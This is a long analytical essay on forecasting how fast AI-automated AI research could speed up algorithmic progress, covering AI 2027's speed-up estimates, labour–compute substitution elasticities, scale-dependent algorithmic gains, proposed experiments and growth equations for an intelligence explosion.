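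The AI Futures Model takes roughly the square root of all coding labour, so a chip that doubles the speed of each AI copy has the same effect as one that runs twice as many copies. One of its developers has agreed that human and AI labour should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel.

AI 2027's milestones separate speed from the number of copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5 per cent of its compute. Together these give 900 times the labour, before counting the agents' higher skill. With equal weights and fixed compute, throughput in the AI Futures equation rises 4.4 times if this labour is entered as 900 times as many coders, and 7.8 times if it is entered as 30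 times the speed and 30 times the copies.

### The speed-ups in AI 2027

AI 2027 does not use a production formula to get its speed-ups. Dean lists them beside his forecasts of copies and speeds for 2027.

| 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second | Speed-up in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 4 times |
| April to June | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 10 times |
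| July to September | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 50 times |
| October to December | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 2,000 times |

Over the year, the total number of tokens grows by a factor of 3.7 and the speed-up grows by a factor of 500. Even if research sped up in proportion to the number of tokens, each token would have to contribute about 130 times as much by the end of the year. Nearly all of the increase in the speed-up therefore comes from assumptions about how good the AI researchers become.

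The story in AI 2027 uses fewer copies, with 200,000 in March, 250,000 in June and 300,000 in September, but the same speed-ups of 4, 10 and 50. It attributes the modest speed-up of 4 to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour, and says the speed-up of 50 isn't higher because the company lacks compute for experiments. These reasons support choosing low speed-ups but don't determine their specific values.

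The numbers come from the takeoff supplement, which assigns a speed-up to each milestone: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for an AI system that matches the best human researcher at everything in AI research, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence in general. The supplement assumes little or no growth in compute for each value. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation moves gradually from one value to the next, so we would expect intermediate figures such as 10 and 50. Dean describes his figures as quarterly averages, but the 2,000 is the value for a milestone that the scenario reaches only in December.

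*The superhuman coder.* Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast while experiments still take as long as before. They then guess how much faster coding would speed up research in other ways. A company usually divides its chips among several projects, because one team could not keep them all busy while it was still writing code. If the code is ready almost at once, the company can give all its chips to the most important project for a while, which they estimate would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments gives another factor of 1.2 to 2, as does wasting less compute on bugs and on experiments that continue after the result is clear. More informative experiments give a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Blind spots shared by all copies of the AI multiply the result by 0.8 to 1. Together these give 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call "just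 a guess".

The same method gave 417 for the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, but they rejected that figure as too high. They relied instead on two calculations that use surveys, one of which starts from the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time.

| Step | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | A small poll, adjusted by judgement |
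| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | A list of ways that extra labour could help |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | A survey of eight researchers |
| Copies share blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| All steps together | 26 (8 to 139) | |

### How a poll became a speed-up of 7

The first row of that table depends on how scarce experiment compute is. Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their working time. The speed-up is therefore 30 multiplied by the speed at which research would go with a thirtieth of the compute.

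In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said how fast their own research would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 times the current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because research at the leading companies uses more compute. To get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they used the formula

*0.4^(log 30 / log 10)*

The stated result is 22 per cent, which gives a speed-up of about 7 (30 × 0.22). The formula gives 26 per cent and a speed-up of 7.7, though the error is small compared with the uncertainty in the poll. The unadjusted 0.6 would give a speed-up of 14, and the lowest answer in the poll, 0.2, would give 2.8. The forecasters also disagreed about whether to account for AI systems working around the clock. Lifland would have raised the speed-up from 7 to about 10, while Kokotajlo kept it at 7.

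This calculation implicitly uses a Cobb-Douglas production formula, with exponents of about 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for the speed of the staff, because it assumes that every tenfold cut in compute slows research to 40 per cent of its previous speed. We can compare it with a CES formula whose weights are set so that the first tenfold cut has the same effect.

| All staff work | Cobb-Douglas | CES, elasticity 0.87 | CES, elasticity 0.6 |
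|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times as fast | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 times as fast | 64 | 35 | 8.6 |

At 30 times the speed, the answer to the poll affects the result much more than the choice of rule does, but at 1,000 times, the choice of rule changes the result more than sevenfold. The forecasters were reluctant to extend the poll result as far as a hundredfold cut in compute.

### What the other surveys asked about compute

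The 2.5 in the third row comes from a survey of eight people the forecasters describe as friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6.25 times, while the forecasters had expected 4. Because a real company already has some excellent researchers, the forecasters assumed that making everyone as good as the best would bring half of this gain on a multiplicative scale, so they took the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the result as applying to a fixed compute budget, but their paraphrase of the question does not mention compute.

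The other calculation uses a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast, which is again 900 times the labour. They were told to assume that compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. Their estimates of the overall speed-up in progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5.

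Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to about 10 because roughly half of current progress comes from growing training compute, which AI researchers would not speed up. They then multiplied by the 2.5 from the survey of eight to get 24. The AI Futures equation, with fixed compute and equal weights, gave 4.4 to 7.8 for the same 900-fold increase, somewhat below the figure of 10.

The forecasters were surprised that their two calculations agreed so closely, at 26 and 24, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both results include the same figure of 2.5 from the same eight people. As the supplement describes them, none of the surveys asked directly how fast research would go with vastly more labour and the same compute. The poll asked about a change in compute with the same staff, the survey of eight asked about a change in the staff's skill, and the five employees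 assumed that compute would grow.

The survey of five employees also gives reason to doubt the method used to estimate the superhuman coder's speed-up. The employees estimated several separate effects of the extra labour, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. The product of those estimates was 14, almost three times their direct estimates of the overall effect. People seem to count some gains more than once when they estimate each effect separately. If the 5.8 for the superhuman coder is too high by the same factor, the speed-up would be about 2 instead of 5. The comparison is rough, because the employees were judging AI systems that could do all of their colleagues' work.

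### How much the hardware matters to these speed-ups

For the milestones beyond the best human researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from the survey of eight respondents, who attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which takes the speed-up from 25 to 250. For general superintelligence they multiply by another 8, which gives 2,000. Continuing at the same rate would have given a factor of about 18, but they chose a lower one because they expect diminishing returns. Both estimates therefore depend on the assumption that differences in taste between human employees continue far beyond the human range.

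Hardware enters the forecast mainly through the definitions of the milestones. To check that a company could run enough fast copies, the forecasters take 10 million H100-equivalents and assign 5 per cent of them to running AI researchers. They estimate that this share would run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second, which they equate to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best human. The 50,000 agents are about 30 times the number of researchers they expect the company to have.

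With half the hardware, a company might need more efficient software before it met the definition, so the milestone would come later. But the speed-up attached to the milestone would still be 25. The simulation has no growth in training or experiment compute. It also treats the speed-ups as exact numbers, so the range of 8 to 139 around the estimate of 26 doesn't affect the range of dates in the supplement.

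## Estimating whether labour can replace experiment compute

Early arguments about compute bottlenecks used elasticities of substitution from other industries, because nobody had measured one for AI research. Epoch AI, in a passage that Forethought quotes, used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that an acceleration on fixed hardware would fade after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead estimated the elasticity from the choices of AI companies. One of their two estimates implies that labour can readily replace compute, and the other implies that it cannot do so at all.

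### An estimate from wages and chip prices

When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the ratio the same. Under the CES formula, a company that chooses the cheapest mix follows

*log(research compute / staff) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant*

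where σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope.

Much of the data is guesswork. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include employees who do no research. DeepMind's accounts show what it paid its staff in most years, but OpenAI's do so only for 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using. Research compute is the roughest figure. Whitfill and Wu estimated the compute used to train each year's released models, then assumed that every company used a third as much for research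 in every year, because that was the ratio in OpenAI's reported 2024 spending.

The resulting elasticity is 2.58. At any value above 1, research has no ceiling, because enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of chips.

### Why larger frontier models reverse the answer

This first regression treats a unit of compute as equally useful to researchers in 2014 and 2024. But the largest models grew enormously over that decade, and improving a large model may require large experiments. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

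*experiments = x × research compute / training compute*

Here *x* depends on how small an experiment can be while still predicting the result at full size. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is good enough, *x* is 1,000.

The following invented example shows why this changes the answer. Wages stay constant throughout.

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 |
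| Research compute per employee | 1 | 100 |
| Compute in a frontier training run | 1 | 100 |
| Price of a frontier experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Frontier experiments per employee | 1 | 1 |

The estimated elasticity is 2 if we measure the research input in compute, which became ten times cheaper while the company's use of it per employee grew 100-fold. The estimate falls to 0 if we measure the input in frontier experiments, because they became ten times more expensive and the company ran just as many per employee.

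The real data show much the same pattern. The second version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which the model does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for fixed proportions. With equal weights on the two inputs, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research output about 330-fold if the elasticity were 2.58, but would not raise it at all if the elasticity were 0.

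### What 27 observations can settle

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data.

| Data | Observations | Elasticity, compute version | Elasticity, frontier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
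| Adjusted using local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Researchers may have become more productive, which could have raised both their pay and the compute each of them used. To exclude this effect in the last row, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the wage changes that could be predicted from local wages for skilled workers.

They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. Because it is below 1, it brings back a ceiling, of about 325 with equal weights. The estimate is also statistically compatible with 1, but it shows that the first answer depends on how one calculates the price of a chip-hour.

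The difference between the two versions is too large to be noise. The standard errors are 0.66 and 0.42 even after allowing for errors in the guessed data, so more observations of the same kind would not show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the compute version, since adding training compute to a correct regression should not have changed the elasticity. But this is a weak test with their data. They set research compute at a third of training compute, so the frontier regression has the same series on both sides. Its elasticity depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices once training compute is held constant. They acknowledge that this essentially assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed.

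The ratio of one third is doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on its other R&D compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not change the elasticity, but an error that grew or shrank over the decade would. The method also assumes that companies could buy all the compute they wanted at the rental price, which is hard to believe for years when chips were scarce.

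Compute per employee rose throughout this period, whereas automated research would bring far more labour per chip. Even perfect data from the period would therefore describe a change in the wrong direction. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive a year later. A modeller can cite those findings for the claim that whether labour can replace compute depends on how much of the research needs large experiments, but not for a value of the elasticity.

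### The case for a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks that estimates from other industries overstate the bottleneck. He reports a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for the exponent *ρ*, or elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. For AI research, he considers a *ρ* of −0.2 to 0 most likely, or an elasticity of 0.83 to 1.

His main evidence is the maximum speed of software progress that each value implies if a company suddenly had unlimited, superintelligent research labour but only its present chips. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. With equal weights on labour and compute, a maximum of about 30 times today's speed corresponds to an exponent of −0.2.

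But company spending suggests that the weights are not equal. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, compute's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59 per cent. A broader calculation gives about 75 per cent, and they use the average, 67 per cent. The table compares the ceilings for the two weights.

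| Exponent *ρ* | Elasticity | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

With two thirds of the weight on compute, a ceiling of 30 requires an elasticity of about 0.89 instead of 0.83. Davidson's argument is about the ceiling, so a modeller who accepts it should set the ceiling directly, then calculate the elasticity from the ceiling and the model's weight on compute.

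Davidson also gives good reasons to doubt that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Most of these estimates measure the short-term effect of changing the ratio of workers to machines by a factor of about two. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around the input that has become abundant, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. The estimates also cover extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones. And a factory has no equivalent to testing an idea on a smaller model or stopping an experiment early once the result is clear. However, Davidson warns that nobody has tested the CES formula over changes of many orders of magnitude, and this applies to his own range too.

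Some improvements need few large experiments. Researchers can write better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and checks its work, or fine-tune a model on better data. Davidson argues that progress needs only one such route to remain available, so the route that uses the least compute will matter most. It is unclear how much progress each route allows. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast.

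Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, this gain disappears because the same algorithms also improve the frontier model, so an experiment that matches it still takes the same share of the company's hardware. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. This counts against the idea that progress depends on the number of frontier experiments, but it does not show that progress would have continued if experiments had stopped getting bigger.

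Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, this increase would take more than ten years. A tenfold ceiling on research speed-up would therefore rule it out, and with a 15-fold ceiling research would have to run at 70 per cent of its maximum speed all year. Davidson's probability does not cover smaller accelerations, such as five years of progress in one.

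### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold for large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for methods introduced between 2012 and 2023. They trained language models with up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured how much less compute a newer method needed than an older one to reach the same score.

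Most of the methods reduced the compute by less than half and saved about the same proportion at every size tested. The transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, saved a larger proportion at larger scales. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend continues beyond the tested range, the saving reaches about 77 times at the scale of training runs in 2017.

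Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the 2023 scale of about 10²² operations and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch to transformers and a factor of 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more training text. These two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For small models, all the changes they tested or took from other studies give a combined gain of less than 100 times.

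Small tests can favour the wrong idea, which is a problem for a developer with plenty of research labour but few chips. Suppose one method halves the compute needed at every scale. Another cuts it only 1.2-fold in a small test, but that factor grows by half with every tenfold increase in scale. In a run a million times larger, the second method cuts compute almost 14-fold, yet a team that looked only at the small test would have chosen the first. Some methods might harm small models and help large ones. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

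The developer would also benefit less from the ideas it did find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, better algorithms can add much more capability at a large training budget than at a small one. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm quality. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

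This does not prove that the bottleneck is tight. The figures for 2023 are extrapolated a long way from very small models, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found almost no sign that newer methods improve faster with scale. That study fitted statistical models to published results from many teams, while Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures under controlled conditions, which is better evidence about the transformer in particular. Neither study tested the methods at the largest scales.

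The experiments also show that small tests can reveal an advantage that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper trend with models of under 30 million parameters, by testing several sizes instead of one. They also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at about 10¹⁹ operations. The biggest advance of the period was therefore visible at a scale that one H100 could now reach in under three hours at full speed. These results don't show how much compute researchers spent on ideas that failed, or whether the next advance will be visible at such a small scale.

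Developers may also have found methods that favour large models because they were building large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

A developer has to test a method at the scale at which it will be used before relying on it. If a reliable check takes 1 per cent of the compute of a frontier run, and the experiment budget equals one such run, the developer can run 100 checks, however many ideas its researchers propose. Extra labour can help it choose better ideas to check.

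### Interviews with five researchers

Forethought interviewed the five AI company employees for the survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. The interviewer first asked each researcher to recall a project that had taken at least a month, and to say how long it would take with the 30 fast AI copies of every employee and what would prevent it from going even faster. The interviewer then asked how long the company would need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some researchers chose other periods.

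| Researcher | Speed-up over 3 to 5 years of progress | Speed-up over 10 years | Speed-up over 30 years or more | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 | | | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | | | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | | 15% to 20% |

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They disagreed in the last column, which covers the experimental part of a project. Davidson's case relies heavily on smaller experiments, and estimates of their value range from 5 per cent to a factor of 10. The researchers also differed on whether the speed-up would last. The first and fifth expected it to grow over longer periods, while the fourth expected it to fall from 10 to about 3.

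The answers don't isolate the effect of labour, because compute kept growing in the scenario and the AI copies had additional compute of their own. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

The answers alone don't determine an elasticity, because the result depends on the weights assumed for labour and compute. With fixed compute and equal weights, 900 times the labour speeds up research 5-fold (the average answer) at an elasticity of 0.72 and 10-fold (Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure) at 0.83. But Cobb-Douglas also gives a speed-up of about 10 if compute has two thirds of the weight. The two models diverge as labour grows further. With 900,000 times the labour, the speed-up would be 23 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 97 under Cobb-Douglas. Future surveys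 should therefore ask about at least two very different amounts of labour, with compute held fixed in both.

### Experiments with different compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistics on past research will not resolve the dispute. Companies build on ideas from universities and from other areas of AI, so their own staff and chips produced only part of their progress. Labour and compute also grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each researcher improves the algorithms. They would also test how well methods from small training runs work in large ones.

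A feasible version could use a task such as reducing the compute needed to train a small language model to a given score. Each team would get a month and a randomly assigned budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 H100-hours. At $3 an hour, the largest budget would cost $30,000. Each team could then do a different task with another budget, which would separate the effect of compute from the team's skill. The table shows the research output each rule predicts with equal weights, as a percentage of output at the full budget.

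| Compute budget | Cobb-Douglas | CES, elasticity 0.87 | CES, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 71 | 70 | 68 |
| A tenth | 32 | 29 | 21 |
| A hundredth | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| A thousandth | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Halving the budget would reveal almost nothing, because the three predictions are within 3 points of each other. Even if the budget were cut to a hundredth, distinguishing an elasticity of 0.87 from Cobb-Douglas would take many teams, because luck greatly affects research results. The experiment would also have to vary the amount of labour to estimate the weights. Finally, the organisers should test the winning methods on models larger than any team's budget allows, or the experiment would miss the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

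Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organisations could carry out that last step at the scale of the largest models. One reader of their proposal doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what prevents AI from automating research tasks. That is a different question, because AI systems could automate every task and still have to wait for experiments.

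Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. One is to use AI systems as the researchers, which makes it affordable to repeat the experiment many times with identical labour. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help set the weights, but doubling, like the halving in the table, is too small a change to reveal the elasticity.

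In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from experiments that randomise labour and compute budgets, and they cite no study that had run one. Tadepalli's October 2026 model leaves the role of experiment compute to future research. The closest test Cunningham and colleagues report is METR's from July 2026, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent speedup.

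The agents' results come from a single run, and their costs combine inference with experiments. The agents may have run out of ideas, or they may have needed more experiments to test the ideas they had. Repeating the test with a fixed budget for experiments and a rising one for inference, and then the other way round, would help distinguish between these explanations.

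## From research effort to accelerating or fading progress

A developer that doubles its research effort makes faster progress at first, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. When AI systems do the research, each improvement also gives the developer more or better researchers, which counteracts the growing difficulty. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

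### The growth equation

Most of the models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

*growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β*

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With *λ* = 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 50 per cent. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 0.5, each doubling of A slows growth by 29 per cent if research effort stays the same.

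To keep A growing at a steady rate, a developer has to raise R^λ as fast as A^β rises. A then doubles λ/β times each time R doubles. This ratio, the return to research, is 1.2 in the example. A modeller can estimate it from historical data without knowing either exponent. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this shortcut works only if algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a roughly constant rate.

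### When progress speeds up on fixed hardware

Suppose AI systems do the research and the developer's chips stay the same. Research effort then depends on how good the algorithms are. Let *φ* be the percentage by which R rises when A rises by 1 per cent, so that R is proportional to A^φ. The growth equation becomes

*growth rate of A = c × A^(λφ − β)*

Progress speeds up if this exponent is positive, which is the same as

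*return to research × φ > 1*

With a return of 1.2, the developer needs 1.78 times as much research effort after each doubling of A to keep up its pace. If *φ* is 1, the better algorithms double research effort and progress accelerates. If *φ* is 0.5, they multiply it by only 1.41, so progress continues but slows. Under this equation, progress could fade even if AI systems did all of the research, whereas the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

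### What better algorithms add to the same chips

In AI 2027, for example, the leading company shrinks its best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027. Dean's group of four inference chips runs 300 copies of the larger model at 230 tokens a second. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model's weights take up 1 TB instead of 5 TB. If each copy's KV cache also shrinks fivefold, the group can run 1,500 copies at the same speed. If the caches stay at 25 GB, the bandwidth saved on weights raises the total to only 460 copies. Cutting parameters fivefold can therefore increase research labour by a factor of five or by about half, depending on whether the caches shrink too.

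Dean forecasts that the number of tokens will grow 3.7-fold over the year, which includes a modest gain of this kind. The chips assigned to AI researchers roughly double, so output per chip rises by a factor of about 1.7. Each copy also runs almost twice as fast.

Experiment compute doesn't grow one for one with algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms don't free any chips from experiments that have to match the developer's best model. Suppose the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to A^e, where *e* is between 0 and 1, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If labour and experiments have equal exponents in a Cobb-Douglas formula, then

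*φ = 0.5 + 0.5e*

With a return to research of 1.5, progress accelerates only if *e* is above one third. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, *φ* falls as AI labour grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, equal weights and *e* = 0, *φ* drops from 0.5 to about 0.25 by the time labour has grown a thousandfold. Acceleration can therefore start and then fade without any change in the chips.

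Higher capability pushes *φ* up. A developer can use more efficient training to make a better model instead of a cheaper one. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, used this way, a doubling of training efficiency is worth about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. Their estimates were 1.7 doublings based on small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 based on studies of human productivity.

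### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Hardware stays fixed from then on. They count any improvement that is as useful as twice as many copies as one doubling of software, and estimate that such a doubling has recently taken three months. They draw the four main inputs at random from these ranges:

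| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research with fixed experiment compute, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on parallel research labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Their *r* already includes *φ*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. The table uses *p* = 0.3 and ignores the limits of software.

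| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 40 days | 230 days |
| 1 | 1 | 11 days | 114 days |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 8 days | 98 days |
| 2.4 | 0.89 | 4 days | 70 days |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, software would become infinitely good after about 11 months. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden lower *r* by a constant amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limits of software. Starting from 1.2, *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

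In 57 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. The paper rounds these figures to 60 and 20 per cent and warns against trusting the exact numbers. A year of progress means the amount made in a recent year, when half of the gains came from more compute, so three such years require six years' worth of software progress. With all four inputs at their medians, the formulas give about four years of progress in the first year.

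Progress can accelerate without being fast. With *r* = 1.2 and an initial speed-up of 2, progress accelerates, but the first year brings little more than one ordinary year of progress. With *r* = 0.8 and an initial speed-up of 32, three years of progress take well under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

The median *r* of 1.2 started as a measurement and went through five adjustments.

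| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in image recognition per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

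Davidson and Houlden's cut for experiment compute, from 4 to 3, looks small. Their formula gives labour and experiment compute equal exponents, so if both grew equally fast in the past, half of the return would disappear once experiment compute stopped growing. The estimate would then fall from 4 to 2 at that step and end at about 0.8. If the range around it stayed equally wide, the chance that progress accelerates at first would drop from about 60 to 40 per cent. They chose a smaller cut because they consider experiments near the size of the largest training runs the most important, and growing compute had not increased the number of those experiments.

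Their estimate of how far software is from its limits is even more speculative. They suppose that the first AI able to do all the research will take 10²⁸ operations to train, 10,000 times their estimate for a human lifetime of learning. They then add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for improvements on human learning, such as better data and learning rules that brains cannot use. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of progress.

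Starting at full automation also ignores earlier AI systems, which may already have found the easier improvements. In a variant, AI's contribution builds up over five years instead. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is then 59 per cent, and the chance of fitting ten years into one rises to 32 per cent. The explanation given is that this variant starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

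### Feedback through research taste

In the AI Futures Model, scarce experiment compute limits how much extra coding labour can add. The model's developers therefore check whether better research taste could keep speeding up fully automated research with coding labour and compute fixed.

In the median case, doubling effective compute improves AI research taste by a factor of 2^0.248, or 19 per cent. Ideas get harder to find at a rate of *β* = 0.315. The model has already reduced labour and compute for parallel work, so *λ* is 1 here, and acceleration requires the first exponent to be larger than the second. It is smaller, so each doubling of research speed takes

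*2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2*

times as long as the previous one. The inputs are uncertain enough that the doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. In 17 per cent, they get faster at least as quickly as in AI 2027's takeoff model, where each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last.

The other 62 per cent of runs don't necessarily lead to slow progress, because compute grows in this model. More training compute gives the AI researchers better taste even when the algorithms stay the same. If training compute grows steadily, taste keeps pace with the rising difficulty of ideas when

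*growth rate of A = 0.248 / (0.315 − 0.248) × growth rate of compute*

Algorithmic efficiency would then double 3.7 times for each doubling of compute. This calculation leaves out the model's upper limit on taste and the extra experiments that more chips allow. Research would also take many years to approach the steady rate. But the calculation explains why growing hardware can produce fast progress when the feedback through taste falls slightly short of sustaining itself.

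The timing of automation matters for the same reason. In one run, superintelligence arrived 2.7 years after the automated coder. When the developers changed the inputs so that the automated coder arrived around 2040, the gap grew to a little over four years, and it was nearly the same whichever input they changed. They think the main reason is that compute grows more slowly by then.

### Testing the loop with a capability index

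Cunningham and colleagues split *φ* into two parts: how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

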